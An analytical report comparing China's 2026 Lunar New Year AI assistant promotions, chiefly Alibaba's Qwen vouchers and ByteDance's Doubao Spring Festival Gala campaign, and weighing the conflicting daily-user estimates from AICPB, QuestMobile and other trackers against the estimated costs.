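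Wu rejected the idea that the campaign was just an aggressive subsidy. He said that ordering tea or cinema tickets might look simple, but it was the first time AI had really taken part in people's buying decisions. He cared less about the number of daily users than about how often people gave the command "Qwen, help me", which he saw as a sign of habit.

People gave that command more than 5 billion times between 6 and 17 February, according to Caixin. That is at least 25 commands for every order, though an order was supposed to take only two or three turns. Some people were presumably asking for other help, which would support Wu's view. But others must have been repeating requests that the overloaded app had refused. Because each failed attempt could have raised the count, it is a poor measure of habit for a period when the app often didn't work.

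The average time people spent in Qwen fell from 7 minutes a day in the first week of the campaign to 3 minutes in the week of New Year's Eve, according to Wallstreetcn's summary of Morgan Stanley's research. The bank interpreted this as weak engagement, but we can't infer much from this about the ordering feature, because a good one should be quick to use.

Travel bookings should be a better test of Qwen than tea orders, because a 25-yuan voucher covers the whole price of a drink but only a small part of a flight. Somebody who booked a flight through Qwen therefore had more reason to care whether it worked well. Wallstreetcn reports that flight orders rose 540% from the previous month, hotel orders 161% and attraction ticket orders 2,429%. Alibaba gave no totals, though, and few people used these features in January. Travel also peaks around the New Year, and over 40 travel brands were offering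 Qwen users discounts of up to 300 yuan. Cinema bookings rose 372-fold over two days, but Qwen had only just started selling the tickets.

The American retailer Walmart made something closer to the missing comparison when it tried selling products inside ChatGPT. *Alibaba’s latest Qwen subsidies are a bet on agentic commerce* (Lin, 2026) cites a Wired report that shoppers were about a third as likely to buy when they had to pay inside the chatbot as when they clicked through to Walmart's website. ChatGPT brought in new customers at about twice the rate of search engines, which suggests that people liked its help with finding products but preferred to pay elsewhere. Walmart's result may not apply to Qwen, whose users already had Alipay accounts, or to a cup of tea, which takes less thought than many purchases. Still, it gives reason to doubt that people will choose to pay inside a chat without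 a subsidy.

Lin thinks the campaign is better evidence of where Alibaba wants the market to go than of whether it is already there. *China’s AI freebies are a show of fear and greed* (2026), a Reuters commentary in the Oman Observer, similarly argues that one-off subsidies are a poor way to build loyalty.

Alipay's later figures support the sceptics. AI Pay had processed 300 million transactions by late May, according to Electronic Payments International. The 120 million in one week of February averaged about 17 million a day. If all of Qwen's nearly 200 million holiday orders went through AI Pay, it processed only about 100 million more transactions over the following three months, or roughly 1 million a day.

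The estimate depends on February's total, which is uncertain. China Daily's *AI-supported services score big in holiday season* (2026) gives more than 120 million transactions for the whole month, but this may just repeat the weekly figure. If the month's total was close to 120 million, the later average could have been about 2 million a day. Either way, daily transactions fell by around 90% from the campaign's first week. AI Pay also handles payments in other apps and on smart glasses, and some Qwen vouchers were valid until the end of April, so even fewer people were ordering through Qwen with their own money.

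## What did ByteDance do differently with Doubao?

ByteDance entered the contest last and relied more on television than on cash. Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba were already giving money away when ByteDance announced Doubao's campaign on 10 February 2026, six days before New Year's Eve. Alibaba used free tea to get people to open Qwen, while ByteDance would have the hosts of China's biggest television show ask viewers to open Doubao.

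Weeks earlier, on 28 December 2025, CCTV's state-owned parent, China Media Group, announced that ByteDance's cloud-computing arm, Volcano Engine, would be the Gala's exclusive AI cloud partner. *Volcano Engine Named Exclusive AI Cloud Partner for China’s 2026 Spring Festival* (Zhang and Xing, 2025) reported that Volcano Engine would work on the performances, the online activities and the live video stream. Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, said ByteDance won the deal with the highest bid. Huanqiu didn't give the price, so it's unclear whether the deal was cheaper than handing out cash.

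ByteDance's Douyin had also been a Gala partner in 2019 and again in 2021, when viewers opened the app and followed the hosts' instructions to draw cash. Yicai Global suggested at the time that the company wanted to promote Douyin's digital wallet.

### On stage and on screen

Volcano Engine was the gala's official partner, but viewers saw much more of Doubao. Caixin Global's *ByteDance’s Doubao Dominates Spring Festival Gala With 1.9 Billion AI Interactions* (2026) reports that slogans included the assistant's name, the show used its voice and sketches featured it. Doubao also translated song lyrics as the performers sang them and gave background on the acts.

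Some of the performances demonstrated ByteDance's technology. In *ByteDance turns Lunar New Year gala into an AI bonanza*, Cheng describes a sequence in which horses from an ink painting in the style of Xu Beihong gallop and regroup. The directors had asked for it about a month before the show, when ByteDance was only about 30% of the way through training Seedance 2.0, its new video model. Engineers made still images of key moments and built the movement around them, sometimes producing 100 or more versions a week. The resolution of the model's video was too low for the broadcast, so they also built a separate process to enlarge it.

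After another segment, the hosts told viewers that what they had just seen was made with Doubao's image and video tools. An ordinary advertisement could have shown the same pictures, but the Gala's hosts would not have presented them as part of the entertainment.

### What viewers had to do

The first cash draws opened in the Doubao app on 13 February. Users could enter after using AI on a New Year page to write a greeting, make a portrait or profile picture, design a card or produce a short video. The prizes were withdrawable cash. Most winners reported getting between 0.1 and 8.88 yuan, according to iTiger, with 1.66 and 1.88 yuan especially common. The top prize was 8,888 yuan. A typical winner got far less than the 25 yuan that Alibaba gave anyone who logged in to Qwen.

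The main event was three rounds of draws during the New Year's Eve show. A host would invite viewers to open Doubao and make a greeting or a profile picture. GMT8 Press reports that people had to generate text or an image to receive a red packet.

ByteDance's 100,000 technology prizes included Unitree robots, DJI drones and 3D printers. Caixin also lists an Audi E5 Sportback and the use of a Mercedes-Benz CLA. Morgan Stanley valued the products at about 1.5 billion yuan, more than Tencent's whole giveaway, but if 100 million people entered, only about one in a thousand would win one.

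Many of the prizes also advertised ByteDance's business with other companies. Doubao's model runs the assistants in both cars and handles speech for the Unitree robots. Volcano Engine sells access to that model, and Cheng points out that people who like Doubao may later influence what their employers buy. So ByteDance could gain from the Gala even if viewers never paid for the app.

### What ByteDance counted

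ByteDance published its totals on 17 February. It reported 1.9 billion AI interactions, more than 50 million festive profile pictures and more than 100 million greetings. At the busiest moment, its models processed 63.3 billion tokens in one minute. Caixin Global dates that minute to 9:46 p.m., after a host had invited viewers to take part. (The AI-generated timeline attached to the article puts it on 9 February, but the Gala was on the 16th.)

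Accounts differ on the period these totals cover. The lawyer Li, in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, says they all cover the broadcast, which lasted almost five hours. Nikkei Asia gives 1.9 billion as the total for the whole of New Year's Eve. Cheng also gives that figure for New Year's Eve but says the picture and greeting counts cover the holiday campaign. If Cheng is right, some of the pictures date from the draws that began on the 13th.

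One user can also account for many interactions. Dao Insights' *ByteDance turns Spring Festival Gala into AI showcase with Doubao surge* explains that the count covers everything from tapping a suggested prompt to having the assistant generate a reply. Under a count that broad, a viewer who makes a profile picture, writes two greetings, asks what a lyric means and taps three suggestions would add seven interactions but only one daily user. Reuters called the 1.9 billion interactions "AI-related queries", which makes many of them sound more like questions than they probably were.

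The pictures and greetings add up to about 150 million, or 8% of the interactions. At least some of the other 92% must have been simple taps, though ByteDance gave no breakdown. The 50 million pictures mean that at most about 50 million people made one, and probably fewer, since some people would have made several.

Volcano Engine handled 70.3 billion red-packet interactions for Douyin's 2021 Gala, according to Zhang and Xing, or about 50 for every person in China. By comparison, 1.9 billion is small, but generating a picture takes much more user effort and computing power than tapping a red packet.

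The television audience doesn't tell us how many people used Doubao either. China Daily's *2026 Spring Festival Gala amass record 13.5b new media views* (2026) gives 677 million viewers across all platforms by midnight. That would be about three interactions per viewer if everyone had joined in, but many people presumably watched without touching their phones. (Li gives an audience of 1.4 billion, which is roughly China's entire population.)

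### What the busiest minute demanded

Writing a greeting with an AI model takes far more computation than giving out a red packet, because the model has to carry out a huge number of calculations for every token it produces. For a red packet, a computer only has to check that a person is eligible, choose an amount and update a record. A Volcano Engine executive cited by Cheng estimated that a red-packet request needs less than one ten-thousandth of a TOPS (a trillion operations per second) and an AI picture about ten TOPS. Cheng describes the difference as millions of times, but those two numbers give a ratio of at least 100,000.

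The job is harder because so many requests arrive at once. Suppose 6 million people ask for a picture in the same minute, and each picture occupies one processor for five seconds. Serving them all in that minute would take 500,000 processors, while spreading the requests evenly over an hour would take about 8,300. When a host tells the whole country to open an app, the company needs enough computers for the rush or has to make people wait. It can also simplify the task, for example with fixed templates.

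The Gala peak of 63.3 billion tokens a minute is less dramatic next to ByteDance's ordinary traffic. In late December, its models processed 63 trillion tokens a day, an average of about 44 billion a minute. If the Gala figure covers the same range of uses, the peak was only about 45% above that average. The gap may be smaller still compared with a normal December evening, because the average includes the middle of the night.

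The comparison is imperfect because the daily total includes work for companies that rent ByteDance's models, while the Gala figure may cover only the Doubao app. If so, viewers' requests came on top of the usual business traffic. Either way, ordinary use soon caught up with the Gala. By June the models were handling 180 trillion tokens a day, according to TMTPost's *Doubao Model Daily Token Usage Hits 180 Trillion* (2026). That averages 125 billion a minute, about twice the peak on New Year's Eve.

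### Two new models in the same week

ByteDance released two major models just before the show, so the Gala's effect is hard to isolate. ByteDance says in *Seedance 2.0 Official Launch* (2026) that the first, Seedance 2.0, can make 15-second videos with several shots and matching sound, working from text, pictures, audio and other videos that the user supplies. The company concedes that the model still has trouble with fine detail, written text and keeping several characters consistent.

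The second was Doubao 2.0, released on 14 February. ByteDance's *Seed 2.0 Official Launch* (2026) emphasizes long documents, charts and tasks with many steps. The company made the strongest version available in the Doubao app, but office workers and programmers would notice these improvements more than a family making New Year greetings.

Seedance was the more likely of the two to attract the public. Reuters' *China’s ByteDance releases Doubao 2.0 AI model for 'agent era'* (2026) reported that it had gone viral on Chinese social media and won praise abroad, including from Elon Musk. In December, KrASIA's *Doubao hits 100 million DAUs as ByteDance extends its AI lead* reported that popular creative tools, such as one that makes a three-frame photo collage, had already brought Doubao millions of downloads a day. A ByteDance insider said that no other ByteDance product had reached 100 million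 daily active users with so little marketing.

Doubao made no obvious jump on Apple's chart of free apps in China when the models came out. The positions in this table come from Caixin, iTiger and Caixin Global's *ByteDance Unveils Doubao 2.0 AI Model to Tackle Complex Tasks* (2026).

| Date | Doubao's position | Apps ahead of it | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February | 3 | Qwen, Yuanbao | Alibaba had started giving out vouchers |
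| 10 February | 2 | Qwen | ByteDance announced its campaign |
| 14 February | 3 | Afu, Qwen | ByteDance had released both models |
| 17 February | 3 | Afu, Yuanbao | The Gala had taken place |
| Late February | 1 | none | Tencent's cash giveaway had ended |

The chart is weak evidence against the models, though. It ranks apps against each other, so Doubao's downloads could have risen sharply while Afu's rose even more. It also doesn't count people who already had Doubao and opened it to try Seedance.

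*Seedance 2.0 boosted the rapid growth of tofu buns after the festival* (2026), by the app-tracking firm Diandian, makes the strongest case for the video model. ("Tofu buns" is a machine translation of Doubao.) Diandian found that Doubao's iPhone downloads overtook those of Yuanbao and Qwen after the Gala and stayed ahead. It credits the Gala for the peak on New Year's Eve and Seedance for the growth that followed. This explanation is plausible, but Diandian bases it mainly on timing, and Tencent's giveaway ended just as Doubao moved ahead.

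It is also hard to say when Seedance's effect would have begun. In an announcement dated 12 February, ByteDance said it had "recently launched" the model, and *Seedance 2.0* (Team Seedance, 2026) dates the release only to early February. If some people were already using it before the 12th, comparing downloads before and after that date would understate its effect.

### Why did so many people open Doubao?

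The Gala best explains the rise on New Year's Eve itself. The busiest minute came right after a host's invitation, which suggests that viewers were mainly responding to the show rather than to a model released days earlier. Pan and Goh also thought the partnership had probably helped, and Nikkei Asia named it as one reason for Doubao's lead.

Yuanbao also had its best day on New Year's Eve, even though it had no Gala deal. People exchange greetings and red packets that evening, and Tencent had added tools for making holiday pictures and posting them on WeChat. Some of Doubao's rise would probably have happened without the Gala, so its peak is not a direct measure of the show's effect.

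Television seems to have reached people who weren't following the contest online. Between 1 and 18 February, Doubao's work with the Gala produced 42 trending topics on the social network Weibo, compared with 190 for Qwen, according to iTiger. Diandian found that people over 50 made up a much larger share of users for Doubao than for similar apps. The Gala could explain this because families watch it together, although Doubao may have had an older audience before the holiday.

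The effect of the prizes is almost impossible to separate from the effect of the Gala, because its hosts announced the draws. Cash alone is a poor explanation for Doubao's results, since Tencent and Alibaba offered more of it and most of Doubao's winners got a few yuan. A robot or a car may have tempted people who wouldn't pick up their phones for 1.88 yuan, but far fewer people would have heard about the robots without the Gala.

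Doubao's existing lead probably mattered a lot. In December it had nearly twice as many weekly users as second-place DeepSeek, so many viewers could respond to a host immediately without downloading anything. This may also be why Doubao was still third on Apple's chart the day after the Gala. The trackers disagree on how much of the peak the lead explains. QuestMobile's estimates imply that more than half of the people who used Doubao on New Year's Eve were already opening it daily on 10 February, while AICPB's imply that only about a quarter were in early February.

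The evidence that Douyin brought users to Doubao during the holiday is mostly circumstantial. Huanqiu reports that ByteDance's established method is to send users from its biggest apps to its assistant. Douyin could have promoted Doubao to hundreds of millions of people throughout the holiday, but ByteDance's holiday totals don't show how many users came from Douyin. A steady flow of users from Douyin would help explain Doubao's size, but not a sudden peak at 9:46 p.m.

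These causes also worked together. A viewer might have seen the ink horses, opened an app already on their phone because of Douyin, and made a picture in the hope of winning a drone. It would make little sense to assign separate percentages of that person's use to the Gala, the prizes and the other causes.

ByteDance could answer much of the question with data it presumably has. A minute-by-minute count of users would show whether the three draws brought in more people than the moments when hosts only suggested making a greeting. The company could also separate new users from existing and returning ones, and check how many arrived through a link in Douyin. For Seedance, it would help to know how many new users made a video in their first few days, and the actual daily downloads for all of February.

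ByteDance could have measured Douyin's contribution by hiding Doubao's promotions from a random group of Douyin users, the kind of experiment TMTPost recommended for red packets. It couldn't do the same with the Gala, which was broadcast nationally. The closest substitute would be data from a research firm that already records television viewing and phone use in a panel of households. People who watched the Gala differ in age and habits from people who didn't, so the firm would need to compare how much each group's use of Doubao changed that evening, rather than just how much each group used it.

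## Did Doubao really pass 100 million daily users on 16 February?

Doubao almost certainly had more than 100 million daily users on 16 February, Lunar New Year's Eve, but it had probably passed that number before. AICPB reported more than 100 million for that day, and two other trackers, QuestMobile and Diandian, also put it at 100 million or more. The Chinese technology news site 36Kr had reported in December 2025 that Doubao had passed 100 million. The trackers disagree about how fast Doubao grew, when Qwen peaked and which app came second.

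Only Tencent published its own count of daily users over the holiday. ByteDance announced totals for interactions, pictures and greetings, but not for users. Alibaba had not disclosed a daily figure for Qwen by late March, according to Michigan Public. The daily counts for Doubao and Qwen are therefore estimates by outside firms.

### The estimates side by side

AICPB's figures in this table come from Pan and Goh, and most of QuestMobile's come from Wallstreetcn's summary of Morgan Stanley's research. Doubao's figure for 7 February comes from an AI-generated Caixin digest that doesn't name the tracker. The figure is probably QuestMobile's, because it appears next to QuestMobile's figure for Qwen on the same day. The remaining estimate for Doubao comes from Diandian Data (2026).

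| Assistant | Source | Daily users beforehand | Peak | Date of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | AICPB | about 25 million in early February (implied) | over 100 million | 16 February |
| Doubao | QuestMobile | 78.7 million on 7 February, 84 million on 10 February | 144.5 million | 16 February |
| Doubao | Diandian Data | no figure | about 100 million | 16 February |
| Yuanbao | AICPB | 20 million in early February | 50 million | 16 February |
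| Yuanbao | QuestMobile | 7 million in January | 40.5 million | 16 February |
| Yuanbao | Tencent | no figure | over 50 million | announced 18 February |
| Qwen | AICPB | under 10 million in early February | 30 million | 16 February |
| Qwen | QuestMobile | 7.07 million on 5 February | 73.5 million | 7 February |
| Ernie (stand-alone app) | QuestMobile | 627,000 on average in 2026 | 826,000 | February |

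Pan and Goh report that Doubao's New Year's Eve figure was about four times its early-February level. If the New Year's Eve figure was 100 million, the early-February level was about 25 million, though they don't mention that number. Even with QuestMobile's figure of 144.5 million, the early-February level would be only about 36 million.

### How many people used Doubao before the Gala?

AICPB's starting figure for Doubao, 25 million daily users, is less than a third of QuestMobile's and is probably wrong. If 25 million people open an app each day, at most 175 million different people can open it in a week, and only if each person opens it on just one day. QuestMobile estimated that Doubao had 155 million weekly users in mid-December and 179 million in an average week of 2026. Even the December figure would require nearly all users to open Doubao on only one day a week, which is hard to believe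 of the country's most popular assistant.

QuestMobile's estimates also rule out a fourfold rise. Four times 78.7 million is 315 million, but QuestMobile estimated that only 253 million people used Doubao in the whole week from 16 to 22 February. By its figures, daily use rose 72% between 10 February and New Year's Eve.

36Kr's report makes AICPB's starting figure look even less likely. KrASIA's English adaptation of the report says that Doubao's daily users had "officially" passed 100 million, but it attributes this to several unnamed sources, not to an announcement by ByteDance. The original and the adaptation count as one report.

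If both 36Kr and AICPB were right, Doubao would have lost about three-quarters of its daily users in roughly six weeks and then regained them all in two. There is no other sign of such a collapse. The figures from 36Kr and QuestMobile are much closer, as QuestMobile's estimate for 10 February is 16% below 100 million. 36Kr's sources may have been describing an unusually busy day, or ByteDance may count some users that QuestMobile misses.

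### Who runs the trackers?

AICPB's name seems to be short for *AI chanpin bang*, Chinese for "AI Product Ranking". There seems to be no public information about who owns it, where its data come from, how it estimates daily users or what it counts as use. Reuters called AICPB's figures "a private survey" and gave none of these details.

AICPB may take some of its numbers from the companies. Its peak of 50 million for Yuanbao is the same figure Tencent had announced a week earlier, and it probably copied its count of nearly 200 million Qwen orders from Alibaba. So AICPB's agreement with Tencent does little to show that either is reliable.

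QuestMobile, a Beijing company registered as Beijing Guishi Information Technology, is better known. It has sold a database on app use since 2014. QuestMobile's *Company Profile* lists Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu among the companies that use its data, and CNNIC among the research institutions. The profile doesn't list ByteDance, so QuestMobile has no obvious commercial reason to flatter Doubao, although ByteDance may be a customer too.

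QuestMobile explains little more than AICPB about how it gets its figures. Its product descriptions offer clients daily data on app use, downloads, installations and removals, but it doesn't say how many phones it monitors or define an active user. In the data notes to a report on the smartphone market, QuestMobile is precise about brands, explaining for instance that the figures for OPPO leave out Realme and OnePlus, but it lists only its own databases as the source of the data.

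QuestMobile measures stand-alone AI apps separately from AI plug-ins and from assistants that phone makers build into their devices, according to TechNode (2026). Its figure of 144.5 million for Doubao therefore probably leaves out people who message the assistant only inside Douyin.

Companies' own counts tend to be higher than QuestMobile's. Tencent's figure for Yuanbao's peak is at least 23% higher, and 36Kr's figure for Doubao in December is 19% above QuestMobile's for 10 February. In 2019 Baidu claimed 300 million daily users on the night of the Gala, 25% more than QuestMobile's 240 million. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, the Doubao figures are from different months, and companies have a reason to choose the most generous count. But nothing here suggests that QuestMobile tends to exaggerate, and if ByteDance's count was higher by a similar proportion on New Year's Eve,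 it was over 170 million.

### Could different methods explain the gap?

The trackers could disagree because they monitor different people, count different kinds of use or define an active user differently. None of these fully explains the figures.

An outside firm can't see every phone in China, so it may monitor a sample, often called a panel, and scale up the result. For example, if 8% of 10,000 monitored phones opened Doubao on a given day, and 1.1 billion people in China went online by phone, the firm would estimate 88 million daily users. With a random sample of that size, chance would usually move the estimate by no more than about 6 million in either direction, so it couldn't explain a gap as large as the one between 79 million and 25 million.

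A skewed panel could be much further off. One with too few students, for example, would undercount any app popular with students. But this kind of error usually affects an app's ordinary days and its busiest day by similar proportions. AICPB's figure for Doubao rose from about 32% of QuestMobile's in early February to about 69% on New Year's Eve. To produce that change, AICPB's panel would have to miss most of Doubao's regular users but include most of the people who came for the Gala.

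Some trackers count devices instead of people. The market-research firm iResearch counted 1.462 billion devices in use on China's mobile internet each month in early 2026, or about 1.3 for each of the 1.125 billion internet users in CNNIC's survey. If QuestMobile's estimates count devices, dividing them by 1.3 gives about 111 million people using Doubao on New Year's Eve and 61 million on 7 February. Doubao's peak would still be above 100 million, and its starting level would still be more than twice AICPB's estimate.

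Trackers' totals can also differ because some include websites. iResearch's *2026年4月中国头部AI用户行为月报* (2026), a monthly report on AI use, combines people who use an assistant's app, website or API (a connection that lets other software use the model). But Doubao's website was too small to explain the gap of 54 million daily users. It had 56.67 million visits in May 2025, according to Finet's *大模型流量「天花板」已現,Agentic AI 正在突破屋頂*, which is fewer than 2 million users a day even if every visit came from a different person. Visits would have needed to grow about 30-fold by February to fill the gap. Counting the website would also raise a tracker's total for Doubao, so it can't explain why AICPB's total is lower than an estimate for the app alone.

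The same problem arises with assistants inside other apps. People can reach Doubao through Douyin and Yuanbao through WeChat. If AICPB counted these users and QuestMobile didn't, AICPB's figures should be higher for both assistants, but they are higher for Yuanbao and lower for Doubao. Some of the difference in Yuanbao's starting level is due to dates, because QuestMobile's 7 million is for January and AICPB's 20 million is for early February, when Tencent was already giving away cash.

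A stricter definition of "active" at AICPB fits the Doubao figures better. QuestMobile might count everyone who opens the app, while AICPB counts only those who send a request. On an ordinary day, some people open Doubao without sending a request. On New Year's Eve, the Gala's hosts were asking viewers to make a greeting or a picture, so a larger share of the people who opened it would have sent a request, bringing the two counts closer. A stricter definition should also lower AICPB's figure for Yuanbao, but AICPB may have taken that figure from Tencent.

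Even so, a difference in definitions could explain the discrepancy only if more than two-thirds of the people who opened Doubao in early February did nothing that AICPB counted. That's unlikely, because QuestMobile estimates that the average user was spending about 10 minutes a day in the app before the holiday. A mistake in AICPB's starting figure or comparison is at least as likely an explanation.

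### When did Qwen peak?

QuestMobile estimates that Qwen's daily users rose from 7.07 million on 5 February to 58.5 million on the 6th, when Alibaba started giving out vouchers, and 73.5 million on the 7th. AICPB estimates that Qwen peaked on 16 February, at less than half that level. These estimates can't both be right if they count the same thing. By AICPB's figures, Qwen had fewer than 10 million users a day before the campaign and never more than 30 million during it. At those levels, fewer than 130 million people could have used Qwen from 2 to 8 February, even if each person used it on only one day. QuestMobile counted 134 million different people that week.

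Alibaba's order figures support QuestMobile's date. If AICPB is right, Qwen's user numbers peaked several days after daily orders had fallen by two-thirds. Qwen also topped Apple's free-app chart in China from 6 to 13 February, according to Diandian Data, so downloads were probably strongest in the first week.

QuestMobile's detailed estimates are also consistent with Alibaba's order count. QuestMobile estimated that about 14.8 million of the people who opened Qwen on 6 February took part in the giveaway, and Alibaba counted 15 million orders that day. The two numbers didn't have to match, since people could place more than one order and some took part without buying anything, but they should be close if most people used one voucher.

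AICPB's date could be right for two reasons. Alibaba gave out a second set of vouchers from 14 to 17 February, which could have brought people back for New Year's Eve. Qwen was also badly overloaded on 7 February, so many people who opened it may not have been able to do anything, and AICPB would have missed them if it counts only successful requests. But tens of millions of people managed to place orders in the following days, so the overload is unlikely to explain a peak as late as the 16th.

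Morgan Stanley's analysis contains a separate error about Qwen. The bank used QuestMobile's data but gave Qwen about 17 million daily users before the campaign, more than twice QuestMobile's figure for 5 February. Wallstreetcn's summary also gives 17 million as Qwen's average weekly users since the start of the year. The daily and weekly figures could be equal only if every user opened the app every day, so someone probably mistook the weekly figure for a daily one.

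The error affects which app appears to have gained the most daily users. If Qwen started from 17 million, it added 56.5 million by its peak, fewer than the 60.5 million Doubao added after 10 February. If Qwen started from 7.07 million, it added 66.4 million, slightly more than Doubao gained even when measured from 7 February (65.8 million). AICPB's figures show Doubao gaining about 75 million and Qwen between 20 and 30 million, so the trackers don't agree that Doubao's increase was the largest.

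### Which app came second?

AICPB put Yuanbao second, with a peak of 50 million against Qwen's 30 million. MoonFox also ranked Yuanbao behind Doubao and ahead of Qwen in attracting new users, according to Nikkei Asia, which gave no user numbers. QuestMobile instead put Qwen ahead of Yuanbao, at 73.5 million to 40.5 million.

Part of this disagreement may come from comparing different days. In QuestMobile's data, Qwen peaked on 7 February and Yuanbao peaked on 16 February, New Year's Eve. Yuanbao could have been ahead that day even if Qwen had the higher peak. But over the week of 16 to 22 February, QuestMobile estimated that 127 million people used Qwen, more than twice Yuanbao's 56 million.

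AICPB's own monthly ranking, published on 3 March, also put Qwen second in China. ChatGPT had the most monthly users in the world, followed by Doubao and Qwen. An English version of a report by Yicai (2026) puts Qwen's users at 2.03 billion, more than the population of China. The correct figure is 203 million. The same mistake made the giveaway budgets ten times too large in some translations.

The figure of 203 million monthly users is compatible with AICPB's daily figures if most people opened Qwen on only a few days of the month. If Qwen had 10 million users on each of the first five days of February and 30 million on every day after that, its daily counts would total 740 million, or an average of 3.6 days per user. The true average would be lower because Qwen didn't stay at its peak. Such a low average is plausible because many people opened the app to order one free drink.

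So AICPB could be right that Yuanbao had more users on its best day while Qwen reached more people over the month. Tencent's report of 114 million monthly users for Yuanbao supports the monthly ranking, as do QuestMobile's weekly estimates.

AICPB's monthly ranking put Qwen's growth at 552%. If that means growth since January, Qwen had about 31 million monthly users before the campaign. That fits QuestMobile's average of 17 million weekly users, but it is less than a third of the 100 million monthly users that Asia Society reported at the time. Even if nobody used Qwen in more than one week, 17 million weekly users would add up to only about 75 million in a month. The 100 million may include people who used Qwen on a website or computer, or may describe an earlier, busier month.

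AppInChina's *China LLM Index* (2026), last updated in March, reverses the monthly order of Yuanbao and Qwen, giving Yuanbao 104.4 million users and Qwen 87.4 million. It doesn't give a source for its figures or the month they cover. Its monthly figure for Doubao, 212.6 million, is lower than QuestMobile's count for the week of New Year's Eve alone. The index is much weaker evidence than the figures from AICPB, QuestMobile and Tencent.

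### What the sources agree on

Every tracker that published a ranking of the contest put Doubao first, and all three that estimated its daily users on New Year's Eve gave figures of around 100 million or higher. QuestMobile's estimate leaves the most room for error, since it would have to be about 45% too high for the true number to fall below 100 million. AICPB and Diandian give round numbers close to that threshold, so their estimates would be less convincing on their own.

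The date Doubao climbed back above 100 million daily users is less certain than the size of its peak. All three put the peak on 16 February, but Doubao may have passed 100 million a few days earlier. QuestMobile put it at 84 million on the 10th, and ByteDance opened its first cash draws on the 13th. Nothing published so far gives the daily figures in between.

AICPB and QuestMobile also agree that Yuanbao peaked on New Year's Eve at between 40 and 50 million users, and that Qwen had fewer than 10 million before Alibaba's vouchers and at least tripled that number afterwards. They disagree on whether Doubao quadrupled, whether it gained the most users, and whether Qwen's daily peak was lower than Yuanbao's.

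AICPB's figure was for the busiest day of the Lunar New Year holiday, and all three apps lost daily users afterwards. QuestMobile's 79 to 84 million is a better guide to Doubao's ordinary size before the Gala, or perhaps 100 million if 36Kr's sources were right. News coverage has sometimes treated the holiday figure of 100 million as Doubao's ordinary size. In April, for example, Fortune (2026) used it to illustrate Doubao's position as China's most popular AI app.

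## What did the spending buy by the time the vouchers ran out?

By 3 March 2026, when Alibaba's first set of Qwen vouchers expired, the four companies had spent over 8 billion yuan (about $1.1 billion) by Morgan Stanley's estimate. Three of them had announced a combined 4.5 billion yuan. The money bought very high user numbers for a few days and smaller gains after that. Late in the holiday, Qwen still had at least twice as many daily users as before its campaign, though many of them had vouchers left to spend. Doubao's user numbers settled above their earlier level, while Yuanbao lost almost all the users it had gained.

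### Where the 8 billion comes from

Wallstreetcn gives Morgan Stanley's estimate for each company.

| Company | Announced (yuan) | Estimated (yuan) | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 3 billion | over 5 billion | vouchers for 200 million orders, plus advertising |
| ByteDance | no total | well over 1.5 billion | value of the technology prizes alone |
| Tencent | 1 billion | 1 billion | announced red packets |
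| Baidu | 500 million | 500 million | announced red packets |

The lowest figures add up to exactly 8 billion, so the total seems to include little or nothing for several costs, such as ByteDance's Gala partnership and cash prizes. Alibaba also exclusively sponsored four regional New Year galas, in Shanghai, Zhejiang, Jiangsu and Henan, according to Pekingnology.

Tencent's results suggest that its red packets were a small part of its AI spending. Lin reports in *Tencent’s AI push gets harder to price after muted first quarter* that the company's adjusted operating profit was 75.6 billion yuan for the first three months of 2026, and would have been 84.4 billion without newer AI products such as Yuanbao, the Hunyuan models and several coding and office tools. These products reduced profit by 8.8 billion yuan, about nine times the size of the giveaway. Tencent didn't say how much of that was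 spent on promoting Yuanbao.

The ByteDance figure is based on 100,000 prizes worth an average of 15,000 yuan each. ByteDance may have paid less, since robot and drone makers had good reason to offer discounts in return for a mention at the Gala. But it also paid for the partnership and the cash prizes, which probably cost more than any discounts saved.

### Did Alibaba really spend 5 billion?

Morgan Stanley multiplied Alibaba's 200 million orders by 25 yuan, the full value of a voucher. The result is right only if every order used a voucher, every voucher was worth its full 25 yuan to the buyer, and Alibaba paid for all of it.

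Nearly every order probably used a voucher, because everyone who logged in could get one and earn more by inviting friends.

It is more doubtful that every order used the full 25 yuan. The Information notes that 25 yuan could buy a bowl of noodles or a cup of coffee, but many drinks cost less, and Alibaba had to cover only the actual price. If the 102 million drinks cost 15 yuan each and all the other orders used the full 25 yuan, the vouchers would have cost about 4 billion yuan, an average of 20 yuan per order.

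Wu Jia said on 15 February that Alibaba had already spent well above 3 billion yuan. If orders came in at an even pace after 11 February, users had placed roughly 147 million by then, so 3 billion yuan would be about 20 yuan per order. If Wu was counting only vouchers, the average was above 20 yuan, and at that rate 200 million orders cost Alibaba more than 4 billion yuan. If he included advertising and cash prizes, the vouchers could have cost less.

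It's also unclear whether Alibaba paid the whole amount, since shops could have shared the cost, as other businesses did with WeChat's 2015 giveaway. When people spent vouchers at Hema, Alibaba's own grocery chain, Alibaba lost only what the groceries had cost it, not their full retail price.

A campaign cost of 5 billion yuan is consistent with Alibaba's accounts but can't be confirmed from them. Alibaba reported that its "All others" segment, which includes Qwen, made an adjusted loss of 21.2 billion yuan in the first three months of 2026. The loss was 9.8 billion in the previous quarter, chief financial officer Toby Xu said on Alibaba's March results call. A campaign costing 5 billion would explain a little under half of the increase. But the segment's costs also include AI model development, and Alibaba may have charged some of the cost of the free drinks to its delivery business, which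 is in a different segment.

Dolphin Research's *Alibaba 4QFY26 First Take* (2026) also puts the Qwen giveaways at over 5 billion, citing estimates by foreign banks. Those estimates may include Morgan Stanley's, so the report is weak support for the figure.

The campaign was expensive even for Alibaba. The group made an operating loss of 848 million yuan that quarter, compared with a profit of 28.5 billion a year earlier. Without a 5-billion-yuan campaign, it would have made a small profit. But Dolphin Research estimates that food delivery lost much more, about 17 billion yuan in the same quarter.

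### What each added user cost

Based on Morgan Stanley's estimates, Qwen spent roughly 88 yuan for each daily user it added (5 billion yuan divided by 56.5 million users), Yuanbao 30 (1 billion divided by 33.5 million) and Doubao 25 (1.5 billion divided by 60.5 million). These figures change a lot with the choice of tracker and period.

The table includes a calculation from monthly averages, which depend less on one unusual day. *Monthly App Tracker* (Shi and Guo, 2026), a report for the Japanese bank Nomura, uses QuestMobile's data to compare average daily users in January and February. Qwen gained 32.7 million, Doubao 21.3 million and Yuanbao 10.2 million.

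| How added daily users are counted | Qwen | Yuanbao | Doubao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak, Morgan Stanley's figures | 88 yuan | 30 yuan | 25 yuan |
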